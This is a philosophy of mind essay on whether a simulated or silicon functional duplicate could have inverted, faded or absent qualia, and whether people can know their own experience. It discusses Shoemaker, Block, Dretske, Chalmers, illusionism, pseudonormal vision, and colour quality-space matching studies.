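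Udell and Schwitzgebel question whether anyone could learn from the test. People who already think silicon can be conscious don't need it. People who doubt this don't trust a person with a fully silicon brain who says "I'm still conscious", and they have no good reason to trust someone whose brain is half silicon. Making the changes gradually doesn't help, since slow changes are often easier to miss than sudden ones.

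A doubter might reply that real introspection can't be wrong, because a proper judgement about an experience contains the experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel answer that we can then doubt whether the patients in the test are really introspecting. If a person with a fully silicon brain only seems to introspect, patients partway through the test may only seem to as well.

They think the test could still have a more modest use. Schneider doesn't expect chips to match neurons in every small detail, so a patient's report of a change might reveal that a chip was processing information differently from the region it replaced. That would help someone who already believed this kind of processing mattered for consciousness.

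Mara-S could take the chip test in her own world, with simulated surgeons who replace her simulated neurons with simulated chips. But the same computer runs both the neurons and the chips, so she could not learn from a successful test whether the computer gives her the experiences that a biological brain would.

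## Whether people can know their own experience if a duplicate would say the same

A patient who got through the chip test would sincerely report that nothing had changed, but a doubter would have no reason to believe the report. Mara is just as sincere when she says her tomato looks vivid, and everyone believes her. Suppose Mara-S's qualia have faded, so that she sees a dull pinkish grey and calls it vivid. She reaches that judgement by the same process as Mara. If that process produces a false judgement in Mara-S, it isn't obvious what entitles Mara to trust it.

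People can gain knowledge through a process that sometimes fails. They usually know the time, for example, even though they sometimes misread clocks. But someone who misreads a clock can look again and correct the mistake, whereas Mara-S could not correct hers by looking at her tomato for longer. The defender of the reductio argues that if a faded Mara-S were possible, Mara would not know how her own tomato looks. The defender holds that Mara plainly does know, and concludes that a faded Mara-S is impossible.

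### Shoemaker's argument

In *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975), Shoemaker gave a careful version of this reasoning for absent qualia. He was defending functionalism, the view that a state counts as pain because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor had objected that a state might have all of those relations without feeling like anything. Shoemaker replied that if this were possible, nobody could know that they had ever felt anything.

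Pain makes a person groan and look for a bandage, and it also tends to make her believe that something is wrong with her body and that she feels a certain way, which she dislikes. Any state with the same functional role will tend to produce the same beliefs. So if a man were in a state with that role but without the feeling, all his behaviour and everything he noticed by introspection would suggest that he was in pain. Shoemaker could not see what would count as evidence that the man was not in pain.

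A brain scan might show that the man lacks some physical state that the rest of us are always in when we are in pain. But to discover that connection, we first had to establish from behaviour and introspection that we were in pain. Shoemaker argued that if that evidence is good enough for us, it is good enough for the man too, so the scan shows only that his body produces pain in a different way.

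Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, set the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. If absent qualia are possible, how a pain feels makes no difference to what the pain causes.
2. Nobody can know about a feature of a mental state that makes no difference to what the state causes.
3. People know how their pains feel.
4. So absent qualia are impossible.

The second step relies on a causal theory of knowledge, which holds that we can know about something only if it affects us. Shoemaker added that on a similar theory of reference, we couldn't talk about a feature that didn't affect us, so people who described their feelings would be describing nothing. He denied dismissing a claim as meaningless because nobody could verify it. He assumed that when people insist that a real pain must feel like something, they are talking about something they can know.

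### Ersatz pain

Block rejected the first step. He imagined a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head with a little man inside. A bank of lights shows the man what the sense organs are detecting, and a console of buttons controls the muscles. An enormous table on the wall describes your functional organisation, and a blackboard has a number written on it. When a pattern of lights comes on, the man finds the table entry that matches the lights and the number, presses the buttons it lists, and writes a new number on the blackboard. The body does whatever you would do. If you have a headache and call for aspirin, it calls for aspirin too, though the man may feel well.

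If the body feels nothing, it has what Block calls ersatz pain, a state with pain's functional role but no feeling. He used the example to show what would follow if such a state were possible, not to prove that it is, since intuitions about these cases are easy to manipulate. An electrical computer can have the same functional organisation as a hydraulic one without containing any fluid, but it would be silly to conclude that the fluid in the hydraulic computer does nothing. In the same way, the feeling of your headache may be what makes you call for aspirin, even if something else causes the same behaviour in the hollow-headed body.

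Block thinks Shoemaker conflates two claims in his first step. One is that your pain could lose its feeling and still have the same effects. The other is that a different state, in a different sort of system, could have those effects without any feeling. Only the second claim has to be true for absent qualia to be possible, but our feelings would be unknowable only if the first were true.

This is a good answer to the argument as Block set it out. Mara's experience of red can cause her to judge that the tomato looks vivid, even if a silicon process with no such experience causes Mara-S to judge the same. The claim that functional organisation fixes what people judge is therefore compatible with qualia influencing the judgements of people who have them. But an effect can depend on something without revealing it. Someone who sees only the printed answers of the hydraulic computer can't tell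 that it contains fluid, although the fluid helped to produce every answer. If Mara's judgement is like one of those printouts, she can't tell from it that she has the experience, even though the experience helped to cause it.

Shoemaker stood by his conclusion in his 1981 reply to Block, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. He thought the dispute was about what anyone can sensibly say about qualia, a much broader question than whether one argument succeeds.

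### Why Shoemaker allowed inverted colours

Shoemaker accepted that inversion is possible, though the same reasoning might seem to rule it out. If tomatoes can look to Mara-S as grass looks to Mara without any difference in organisation, the particular look of a tomato seems to make no difference to anything either woman could know. But Shoemaker thought it plausible that people with inverted colours would differ in their beliefs as well as their experiences, even if no behaviour could reveal either difference. A belief about a particular look has to be explained by reference to that look, so Mara and Mara-S would express different beliefs in the same words. Chalmers's later example of Mary and Inverted Mary works in much the same way.

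The belief that one's experience has *some* felt quality is different. Shoemaker saw no reason why its causal role could not define it, as he thought causal roles define other beliefs. If so, every functional isomorph of Mara has this belief. The belief would be true for an isomorph with inverted colours and false for one with no experience, which is why his argument threatens the possibility of absent qualia but not of inverted qualia.

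Much therefore depends on whether a Mara-S with no qualia would believe that she had experiences or would merely say so. If Chalmers is right that Mara-S's concept of her own experience would have no content, Mara would have a belief that Mara-S lacked, and Shoemaker could not claim that the two women share the belief but only one is right. A functionalist will answer that a state that guides everything Mara-S says and plans about her feelings is as much a belief as any other.

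Shoemaker also took inversion seriously because someone could notice it happening. In his example, the spectrum is divided into six bands, A to F, and George has normal colour vision until one day A and F swap places in his experience. He says that many things look different, though instruments detect no change in them, and he can now easily distinguish shades on either side of the border between A and B that he used to struggle to tell apart. Later B and E swap, and then C and D. After the third swap George sorts colours as he did at the start, but he reports that each one looks the way its opposite used to. Since his behaviour gives evidence of each swap, it would be hard to deny that together they have inverted his whole colour experience.

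George's colours changed along with his functional organisation, whereas the patient with Chalmers's switch keeps the same organisation throughout. Shoemaker called the idea of an undetectable inversion within one person's life incoherent. This is hard to reconcile with an inverted Mara-S, because if silicon has inverted her colours, we would expect a matching silicon circuit to invert Mara's when surgeons switch it on, and Mara would notice nothing. A follower of Shoemaker who accepts an inverted Mara-S needs to explain why the circuit would not invert Mara's colours too.

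### Dretske's question

Shoemaker started from the assumption that people know they have feelings. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* (2003), agreed that they do, but asked how they know. By a zombie he meant a creature that resembles a human being but isn't conscious of anything. He used zombies only to pose the question, and didn't care whether they are possible.

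When you read a newspaper, you are aware of paper and print, which would be the same if you closed your eyes and were no longer aware of them. You can feel that glass and sandpaper have different textures, but whether you are feeling the glass is not part of its texture. So you can't learn that you are conscious of the newspaper or the glass from the properties you perceive in them.

Dretske argued that even pain, which a zombie lacks, doesn't help you know that you are not a zombie. He defined a "crock" as a rock that you see. If you were a zombie there would be no crocks, so if there is a crock in your garden, you are not a zombie. But crocks look exactly like other rocks, so you can't tell that you have found one unless you already know that you are seeing it. Dretske thought pain was similar. On the theory he favoured, to be in pain is to be aware of some condition of the body, such as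 an injury, and a zombie's body could be in that condition too. He called the condition "protopain" and asked how you know that yours is a felt pain and not just protopain.

People are usually said to know their own experiences by introspection, but Dretske objected that this names the knowledge without explaining it. We learn there is beer in the fridge by seeing a bottle that looks a certain way. Dretske reported that he had experiences of beer bottles but no experiences of those experiences, so he couldn't have learned of them by how they looked. He noted that the philosopher William Lycan, who defends the idea of an inner sense, also denies that this sense shows us any properties of our experiences.

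MIT's *Perception* (2015), a set of seminar notes on Dretske's paper, identifies the assumption behind the problem as the claim that if I know I am seeing something, I must be aware of something that is good evidence that I am seeing it. A critic can reject this, because a person may know some things about herself without inferring them from evidence. But the critic must then explain how this knowledge differs from a confident opinion.

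Dretske asks how we know that we are conscious, and he found it much easier to explain how we know *what* we are thinking. If you think that you are thinking about beer, you can't be wrong about which thought you are having, because your thought about it contains it. Chalmers's direct phenomenal beliefs work the same way for colours, since a belief of this kind contains the colour experience it is about. An inverted Mara-S therefore has no more trouble with Dretske's question than Mara does, and any good answer will work for both.

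### The coincidence argument

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) discusses the problem of explaining why people say that they are conscious and find consciousness puzzling, without mentioning consciousness in the explanation. He expects processes in the brain to provide such an explanation. He calls our dispositions to make these claims and judgements phenomenal intuitions, and gives an argument for the view that they are false.

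1. Processes independent of consciousness fully account for our phenomenal intuitions.
2. If so, those intuitions could be true only by coincidence.
3. They are not true by coincidence.
4. So they are false.

People have argued similarly about religion, saying that if we can explain why people believe in gods without supposing that any exist, those beliefs would be true only by luck. Chalmers, who believes in consciousness, thinks an explanation can leave out consciousness without showing that our intuitions are independent of it. A neuroscientist could explain your belief that there is a table in the room without mentioning the table, and the same brain activity could occur in a hallucination. But if a table caused your belief, the belief isn't true by luck. Our intuitions about consciousness would be true only by coincidence if consciousness played no part in producing them.

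Chalmers therefore thinks the most promising view is that consciousness carries out the processes that lead us to talk about it, much as the fluid carries out the work of Block's hydraulic computer. He admits that this leaves some sense of luck, because something other than consciousness might have carried out the same processes, and we would have been just as sure that we were conscious. He also challenges biological theories on which a silicon duplicate could lack consciousness. The duplicate would have all our intuitions, so biology doesn't seem essential to explaining them.

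In a forum discussion of Mogensen's paper on fading qualia, one commenter applied the argument to simulated brains. The commenter said that introspection responds only to causal structure, which a simulation copies. If the biological brain is conscious and the simulated one isn't, it is a surprising coincidence that the same beliefs are accurate in one and not in the other. On this view, the biological brain has no more reason to trust its introspection than the simulated brain.

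It needn't be surprising that the same belief is true in one place and false in another. Two tourists might carry copies of the same street map when only one of them is in the city it shows. Her map is accurate because somebody surveyed that city. The commenter is asking for a similar explanation of why Mara's judgement fits her experience. If the experience helped to form the judgement, the fit isn't luck. But if natural selection shaped the judgement for its effects on behaviour and the experience merely came along with it, the fit does look lucky.

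Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, described a theory that leaves hardly any luck to explain. The theory holds that experiences are certain carbon-based states of the brain. Our silicon duplicates have no experiences in this sense, because their states are made of something else. But the difference is trivial, and their beliefs about their own states are as true and as well justified as our beliefs about ours. They resemble Putnam's Toscar, who is right about what he calls "water". On this theory, it is no more remarkable that our judgements go with carbon-based states than that our lakes contain H2O.

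If this theory is right, a silicon Mara-S isn't deceived when she says that her tomato looks vivid, because she is using "looks vivid" for a silicon state that she is in. The theory implies that Mara and Mara-S know their own experiences equally well, but also that the difference between them is unimportant. Few people who worry that a simulated person might feel nothing would accept this, since they think it matters a great deal whether she is in agony when she screams.

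### Looking at the experience itself

Many people would say that Mara doesn't need a theory of causes because she is directly aware of her experience, and Chalmers has defended a version of this reply. He holds that acquaintance, an immediate awareness of one's own experience, justifies beliefs about consciousness whatever caused them. According to Dretske, Chalmers says there is something intrinsically epistemic about experience. Dretske answered that there may be, though he had heard the same said about moral qualities. He said this still doesn't explain how having an experience makes a person aware that she has it.

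A 2026 exchange on LessWrong tested the reply on a case close to Mara-S. The post *If digital computers are conscious* argues that any experience a computer has depends on its hardware, not on the program it runs. A commenter imagined a program that emulated their brain in enough detail to talk about qualia just as they did. The post's author said the emulation would have experiences, but wildly different ones from those it described. The commenter asked how they could tell that they weren't in the emulation's position. The author replied that nobody can prove this, and that you can only look at your own experience and accept it as a starting point.

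The commenter also worried that if having qualia isn't what makes the emulation talk about them, then presumably it isn't what makes people talk about them either, since the talk has the same causes in both. The author replied that the post's argument had never relied on what anyone says about qualia, and that it is more sensible to expect similar experiences in creatures with similar biology.

Mara-S could give the author's answer in the same words and just as sincerely. If her colours are inverted, she could also be right, because she looks at her experience and accepts it as it is. But if her qualia have faded, she will look, judge that the red is vivid, and accept something false. If she has no qualia, she will still report that she looked and found them. The emulation in the author's example would also be wrong, because it would accept the description that its program produced and not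 the strange experience that its hardware gave it.

The author could say that a person's experience justifies her, not her report of it. This is a fair point, and it means that Mara and a faded Mara-S have different evidence, since only Mara experiences a vivid red. Mara's inability to convince a neutral judge doesn't count against her. But if silicon had faded her colours, she would have called a dull red vivid just as confidently, and a faded Mara-S can match the direct belief that acquaintance gives Mara most securely. The philosopher Joseph Levine, whom Closer to Truth's *Meta Problem of Consciousness* quotes, accepts that we can know of this acquaintance by thinking about our experience, but finds it unclear how acquaintance could serve as data for a theory.

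### Knowing what a duplicate does not

Perhaps Mara can know her own experience without being able to tell that she isn't Mara-S. Externalists about knowledge hold that whether a person knows something depends partly on facts she may be unable to check, such as how reliably she forms her beliefs. (Content externalism is a different thesis, which concerns what her thoughts are about.) If two drivers' fuel gauges both read half full but one gauge is stuck, only the driver with the working gauge knows how much fuel she has, though both would say the same thing with the same confidence. Similarly, if vivid experiences reliably cause Mara to judge that things look vivid, then she knows how her tomato looks, even if a duplicate is mistaken when it says the same.

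The externalist view and Block's reply to Shoemaker together make a good defence of Mara. Block explains how her experience could affect her judgement even though a silicon process could have the same effect, and the externalist explains why that could be enough for knowledge. The sceptical conclusion then doesn't follow just because nothing internal to Mara-S reveals the difference.

Some philosophers at a conference suggested a quick argument to Dretske. If zombies have no beliefs, then anyone who believes she isn't a zombie is right, so the belief is perfectly reliable and counts as knowledge. Dretske was a reliability theorist and thought this was the right place to look, but he found the answer too simple. It doesn't work for creatures that have beliefs but no felt experience, and on a functional account of belief, a Mara-S with absent qualia would be such a creature. He also denied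 that a belief is knowledge just because it can't be false. Suppose nobody could live without some obscure enzyme. Anyone who believed on a whim that her body contained it would be right, but she wouldn't know it. Dretske thought a person also needs grounds, like those a driver has when she looks at a gauge.

The simulation argument is a problem for the externalist too. If the driver with the working gauge learns that the factory fitted stuck gauges to a large share of its cars, she can no longer simply trust hers. Similarly, if Mara accepts both Bostrom's conclusion and the claim that experience fades in silicon, she has reason to think that many people who judge as she does are wrong. Her judgement may still be reliable, but she now has a reason to doubt it. Externalism therefore supports her confidence best when she doesn't believe the premises of the wrong-qualia argument, and she can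 keep that confidence by rejecting one of them.

### Denying that there are qualia to get right

Illusionists accept the conclusion of the coincidence argument. They hold that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, seems to exist but does not. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) granted that we have a powerful intuition that it is real, but thought the rational policy for now is to distrust that intuition and look for an explanation of the illusion.

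If illusionists are right that there are no qualia, silicon can't invert, fade or remove them in Mara-S, and they can't depend on the substrate. Mara and Mara-S both have brains that register the tomato as red and represent this as a special inner quality. Both women are wrong about that quality in the same way, so nobody has to explain why the judgement is true in one and false in the other. Illusionism therefore avoids the sceptic's puzzle, but it gives up the knowledge that the defender of the reductio wanted to protect. On this view, Mara can know that the tomato is red and that she can pick it out from the leaves, but she can't know that it has a felt look, because it has none.

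Most people find illusionism incredible. Some philosophers argue that it makes no sense, because an illusion is itself an experience. Others say that the existence of experience is more obvious than any argument against it. Frankish thinks that critics who assume experience is real beg the question, and *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that the appeal to obviousness lacks the kind of support it needs. The case of Mara-S gives illusionists some support. If she could exist without qualia, she would find it just as obvious that she had them, so someone who believes absent qualia are possible can't treat the feeling of obviousness as proof. But someone who accepts organisational invariance can deny that anyone has ever had that feeling without having experiences.

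Studying why people talk about experience as they do may not settle the dispute. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main positions on consciousness can explain a person's reports, and that we can't decide which explanation is correct without already taking a side. When Mara calls her tomato vivid, the full explanation could be the realist's, that it looks vivid to her, or the illusionist's, that her brain misrepresents its own activity.

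### Whether the argument applies to inverted colours

The coincidence argument is persuasive because it concerns judgements that could easily have been false. If Mara-S has absent or faded qualia, she is wrong that her tomato looks vivid, so it is fair to ask why Mara was lucky enough to be right.

An inverted Mara-S, by contrast, has true beliefs, both everyday and direct, about how her tomato looks to her. Mara needs no luck to be right about how hers looks, because she would have been right with Mara-S's colours too. She would need luck only to be right that people made of other materials see tomatoes as she does, and ordinary self-knowledge doesn't include that belief. The same is true of alien qualia. The reductio therefore has little force against the version of substrate dependence on which silicon changes only which colours people experience.

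Pleasure and pain raise a separate problem, which Pautz developed from one of Chalmers's examples of luck. Chalmers mentions that we might have lived in an inverted world, where the processes that accompany our pain produced pleasure. Pautz supposes that experiences are distinct from physical states, that they cannot change what physical processes make us do, and that some of them give us reasons by their nature, as a foul taste gives us a reason to stop eating. We then need to explain why, under the laws that link brains to experiences, our reasons match our actions so well. Those laws could have made oranges taste of rotten flesh to people who still gobbled them up and called them delicious. They could even have given everyone the same sensation all the time, like that of floating in a lukewarm pool, while people went on sorting colours and praising sunsets.

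A person who eagerly eats oranges that taste rotten to her can still have a true direct belief that the taste is like *this*. But she is wrong to call it great, and the taste gives her a reason to spit the orange out. Swapping colours creates no such conflict for Mara-S, since neither look gives her a reason to avoid tomatoes. So some inversions are as troubling as fading, and anyone who believes in substrate dependence has to rule them out too.

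For someone who believes that material affects experience separately from organisation, the safest position is that silicon can swap one colour for another but never dulls an experience, blurs two shades together or turns a pleasure into a pain. This restriction needs an explanation, because on this view it would be surprising if a change from cells to silicon altered every colour but none of the similarities among them.

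Shoemaker began to explain this by suggesting that two experiences are alike when they are related in the way that leads a person to take the things she sees to be alike. Isomorphs would then, by definition, share a pattern of likeness, whatever their particular colours were. He worked this out for perception and left open whether it would also cover pain. His suggestion does not help someone who thinks that likeness belongs to the qualities themselves, because on that view the tomato and the orange could look quite different to Mara-S while she sincerely called them similar.

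## What comparing the structure of experiences can reveal

People sometimes find out that their experience differs from other people's. The English chemist John Dalton did in his twenties, and he described his case in a 1794 paper. He had long thought that people gave several colours unsuitable names. Then he happened to look at a geranium by candlelight. Other people called the flower pink, but to him it looked sky-blue by day and red by candlelight. His brother saw the same change, but his friends saw almost none. Dalton also thought a laurel leaf was a good match for a stick of red sealing wax.

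Dalton could have studied the leaf for years without learning how leaves looked to other people. He had a clue that his vision differed from theirs because he found two things alike that they could easily tell apart. Mara-S finds the same things alike as Mara does, so she has no such clue. Whether she could learn anything by comparing experiences depends on how much the pattern of similarities among them reveals about the experiences themselves.

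### A possible case of swapped colours

Some colour scientists have predicted that a few people really do see red and green swapped. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal Vision*, brought this prediction to philosophers' attention. It starts from a simple model of the eye, which has three types of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible. Each type normally contains its own pigment. If r, g and b are the average levels of stimulation in the three types, the eye sends the brain two signals:

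- a red-green signal, r − g
- a yellow-blue signal, g + r − b

Things look reddish when the red-green signal is positive and greenish when it is negative. The yellow-blue signal works the same way, with yellow as the positive side.

In people with red-green blindness, the r cones and the g cones contain the same pigment, either the g pigment or the r pigment. The two levels are then always equal, the red-green signal is always zero, and nothing looks reddish or greenish. On a widely accepted model, a different gene causes each form of the condition. One person could have both genes, and would then have the g pigment in the r cones and the r pigment in the g cones.

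Suppose light from a tomato normally produces r = 6, g = 2 and b = 5 (these numbers are invented). The red-green signal is 4 and the yellow-blue signal is 3, so the tomato looks red with some yellow in it. In a person with exchanged pigments, the same light produces r = 2 and g = 6. The yellow-blue signal is still 3, but the red-green signal is −4, so the tomato should look as green to her as it looks red to other people. She would have learned to call that look "red", and she could tell apart all the colours that other people can. Colour scientists call her condition pseudonormal vision, and Piantanida estimated in 1974 that about 14 in 10,000 men have it.

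That estimate came from theory, not from a survey. Ross noted in a reply to Nida-Rümelin that nobody knew whether anyone had switched pigments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* now describes real cases as unlikely. Nida-Rümelin's argument doesn't require real cases. She holds that philosophers should be reluctant to call a hypothesis incoherent when scientists take it seriously. Some followers of Wittgenstein and some functionalists would have to call this one incoherent.

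An opponent could define the types of cone by the pigments they contain. The exchanged cones would then count as normal cones with unusual wiring, and the person would see red normally. Nida-Rümelin replies that if someone's pigments changed places in adulthood, he would report a drastic change in the colours he saw, yet by this definition his colour experience would not have changed. The definition also implies that the same brain state produces red in most people and green in a few, depending only on which light caused it. The brain has no access to information about which light that was, so it is hard to see how the difference could matter.

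Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, considered it crucial to Nida-Rümelin's case that vision scientists describe the condition as an inversion. A scientist's description is weak evidence about an experience that nobody has compared with anyone else's. But Nida-Rümelin's point about brain states depends instead on the assumption that people in the same brain state have the same sensation, which colour scientists have relied on since the field began.

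Pseudonormal vision is less like Mara-S's condition than it looks. When a pseudonormal woman sees a tomato, her red-green signal goes the opposite way from Mara's, so she isn't Mara's functional isomorph at the level of neurons. Chalmers can therefore accept that her colours are inverted without giving up organisational invariance. She could also learn of the inversion from a doctor who examined her retinas, and careful psychological experiments might reveal it too if red had innate effects on mood that green lacked. But a doctor in Mara-S's world who examined her simulated retinas would get exactly the same results as Mara's doctor.

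### Swaps and replacements

A quality space is a set of experiences with a distance for each pair, which is greater the more dissimilar the two experiences are. Red is closer to orange than to green, for example. Suppose that a woman looks at three tiles and has the experiences a, b and c, and that she rates how different each pair looks. In an even space, the distances might be ab = 1, bc = 1 and ac = 2. In an uneven space, they might be ab = 1, bc = 2 and ac = 2.5. A man who looks at the same tiles has the same three experiences with a and c swapped, so that tile 1 gives him c and tile 3 gives him a. These are their ratings:

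| Tiles compared | Even space: her rating | Even space: his rating | Uneven space: her rating | Uneven space: his rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

They agree about every pair in the even space, so nobody could discover the swap from their ratings, but they disagree about two pairs in the uneven space. Any other rearrangement of the uneven space would also make their ratings differ. For example, if he had a and b swapped instead, he would rate tiles 2 and 3 at 2.5, while she rates them at 2. In general, a swap goes undetected only if it leaves every distance unchanged. Mathematicians call such a swap a symmetry of the space.

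Now suppose that the man has three experiences she has never had, x, y and z, and that their distances from one another are the same as those of a, b and c. His ratings match hers whether the space is even or uneven. So people with an uneven quality space could in principle detect any case of inverted qualia by comparing their ratings, but they could not detect alien qualia like these.

The psychologist Stephen Palmer (1999) called this limit the isomorphism constraint. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, behavioural methods can determine what experiences are like "up to, but not beyond, the criterion of isomorphism". Scientists can discover how a person's experiences are related to one another, but not which qualities are related in those ways.

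### Why human colours are hard to swap

Human colours vary in hue, lightness and saturation (vividness). Locke's example of the violet and the marigold suggests swapping every hue with its opposite, so that red changes places with green and blue with yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this swap would be detectable. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so a person with swapped hues would judge the most vivid colours she called "blue" to be lighter than the most vivid ones she called "yellow", and everyone else would disagree. People can also distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green. She would see bluish reds as yellowish greens, so some that look different to other people would look the same to her.

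Palmer found three swaps that avoid the problem with light yellows:

- red with green
- blue with yellow and black with white
- all three pairs together

Even these inversions face difficulties. Dark yellow is brown, which seems a different colour from yellow, but dark blue is still blue. People readily give light red its own name, pink, but are less willing to name light green. Red also seems warm and blue cool, perhaps not only because people associate them with fire and water. These asymmetries don't guarantee that anyone would notice a real inversion. In the encyclopedia's sense, a "detectable" inversion is only one that would dispose the inverted person to respond differently in some way, and the difference could be very slight.

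Defenders of undetectable inversion have looked for more symmetrical cases. Shoemaker imagined a person who sees only black, white and greys, since black could swap with white and each dark grey with a light one. Block imagined creatures with colour experience much like ours but without its irregularities. According to the encyclopedia, Hilbert and Kalderon argue that neither idea can work, because any quality space must be asymmetrical.

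These findings make the inverted version of Mara-S harder to defend. Her colours were supposed to be swapped with all the similarities between them preserved, and ordinary human colours may not allow that. Suppose that silicon swaps them anyway. Vivid yellow things now give her a darker experience than vivid blue things do, but she still calls the yellow ones lighter because she is Mara's functional isomorph. She is wrong about which of her experiences is lighter, and this is the kind of false belief about present experience that made Chalmers reject fading qualia. A defender of substrate dependence who wants Mara-S's beliefs about similarity to be true should therefore say that her qualia are alien rather than inverted.

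### Matching colours without labels

Comparing two people's quality spaces requires matching the experiences in one with those in the other. Earlier studies usually assumed that the experience a red patch gives you corresponds to the one it gives me, which is what is in question. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used a method that does not make this assumption.

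They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind and whose results on an online test supported this. Participants rated how different the two colours in a pair looked. With 93 colours there are 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and worked out one quality space for each pool, as a table of distances between all 93 colour experiences.

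They then compared pairs of tables by a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. The computer doesn't know which colour produced which row of a table. It looks for a way of pairing off the experiences in the two spaces so that experiences close together in one space have partners close together in the other. The usual measure of a poor match is the sum

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ik} - D'_{jl})^2 \, \Gamma_{ij}\, \Gamma_{kl}$$

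where D and D′ are the two tables of distances and Γ is the matching. The entry Γ_ij says how strongly the matching pairs experience i in one space with experience j in the other.

The three tiles show how the measure works. If two people have the same uneven space, we can score each complete matching by adding up the squared differences between matched distances, counting each pair once. The correct matching, which pairs a with a, b with b and c with c, scores 0. Swapping a and b matches the distance 2 with 2.5 and 2.5 with 2, which scores 0.5. Swapping a and c scores 2, and swapping b and c scores 4.5. The correct matching has the lowest score, so a computer could find it without any labels. In the even space, the correct matching and the one that swaps a and c both score 0, so the computer could only guess between them.

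For 93 colours there are more than 10^144 complete matchings, far too many to try. Kawakita and colleagues let the computer use partial matches, which can be read as probabilities, and ran the search 200 times from different starting points. They kept the matching with the lowest score and only then looked at the labels. For each colour they asked whether its most probable partner was the same colour in the other group, or whether the same colour was at least among the three or five most probable partners. They repeated the whole comparison with 20 random pairs of groups and took the averages:

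| Groups compared | Same colour was the top match | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Typical groups matched one another well, and so did colour-blind groups, but a typical group and a colour-blind group matched hardly better than chance. The likely reason is that reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind space, which is also why Dalton confused a leaf with sealing wax. A conventional comparison would have missed how much this mattered. In the example described in detail, the typical and colour-blind tables had a correlation of 0.66, which many people would take as broad agreement. In simulations, pairs of tables with correlations of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or only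 at chance level.

The computer did much better than chance for all 20 pairs of typical groups, so the colour space these people share is probably uneven enough to expose a large swap. If that space had an exact symmetry, an inverted matching would have scored as well as the correct one, and the computer would have had no basis for matching red with red.

One person whose colours were unusual could still go unnoticed in an average over 128 people. Kawakita and colleagues estimated that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, and according to a University of Tokyo press release, the study allowed no conclusions about individual differences. Ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how the colours look. Someone could rate pink as close to red partly because she has learned that painters mix pink from red.

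The researchers claim less than some of the coverage suggested. They hold that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen criticises the inference from the same structure to the same experience. He points out that large language models can judge colour similarity in ways that match the judgements of people with normal vision, but that this doesn't show the models see colours. Kawakita and colleagues give the same example as a warning about their own results.

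### Children, individuals and brains

Moriguchi and colleagues have since extended the comparisons to children. Their study, which appears in Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), compared the colour judgements of children and adults. According to BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say*, they found subtle differences with age but concluded that young children experience colours almost as adults do. Japanese and Chinese children also gave similar results. This makes it less likely that the shared structure comes mainly from years of using colour words, though the researchers wanted to see more cultures before relying on the comparison.

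In Zimnicki and Rogers's *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, participants compared 58 colours in groups of three, and the researchers built a separate quality space for each person. Each person's space helped predict their answers about colours the researchers had held back. Individual spaces like these are closer to what someone would need to find out whether their own experience was unusual.

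Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026), which draws on a feature in New Scientist, reports that Tsuchiya, who co-wrote the 93-colour study, has found forms of colour experience between the typical and the atypical. It also reports that in tests, people with alexithymia, who have difficulty putting feelings into words, could still tell apart the feelings that different videos gave them. Asking people to compare experiences can therefore reveal distinctions that they can't describe, which makes it a better method than asking them what their experiences are like.

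Another approach is to compare brains. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Bannert and Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people as they looked at reds, greens and yellows. Using patterns found across the group, they could then predict which colour a person was looking at from that person's brain activity alone. Bartels said that this doesn't answer how it feels to see red. If similar brain activity produces similar experience, as Nida-Rümelin's colour scientists assume, the result would be good evidence about feeling. That assumption is reasonable for two human brains, but defenders of substrate dependence deny that it holds between a brain and a computer.

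### Why the tests cannot separate Mara from Mara-S

Suppose that Mara and Mara-S each rate all 4,371 pairs of colours. Since they are functional isomorphs, they give the same ratings and even make the same mistakes. The two tables of distances are therefore identical, and matching each colour with itself scores 0. The result would be the same whether Mara-S had alien qualia, faded qualia or no qualia, because the researchers enter only her ratings into the computer, not her experiences.

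Repeating the whole study in her world wouldn't help either. Simulated researchers would recruit simulated typical and colour-blind people and get the same percentages. A simulated Dalton would discover his colour blindness by candlelight too. The method works for him because his organisation differs from his neighbours', so he judges likeness differently. By hypothesis, silicon has changed Mara-S's experience but not her organisation.

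A test that uses optical illusions has the same limit. In *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, Yampolskiy (2017) proposed showing an agent an illusion it hasn't seen before and asking a multiple-choice question, such as how many black dots it sees. Knowing that the picture is an illusion wouldn't tell the agent which answer to choose. An agent might guess right once, but he argued that giving the same answers as people on a long series of illusions would show that it was experiencing them.

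Mara-S would pass the test whenever Mara did. Yampolskiy accepts that an agent's experiences might differ from the examiner's, but says that an agent with sufficiently different ones would fail. That isn't true of Mara-S, because she would give the same answers as Mara however strange her experiences were. He also considers an agent that passes by running a model of a human viewer, and says that if the model generates experiences, the whole system has them. But that doesn't tell us whether a model of a person, such as Mara-S, generates experiences, or which ones.

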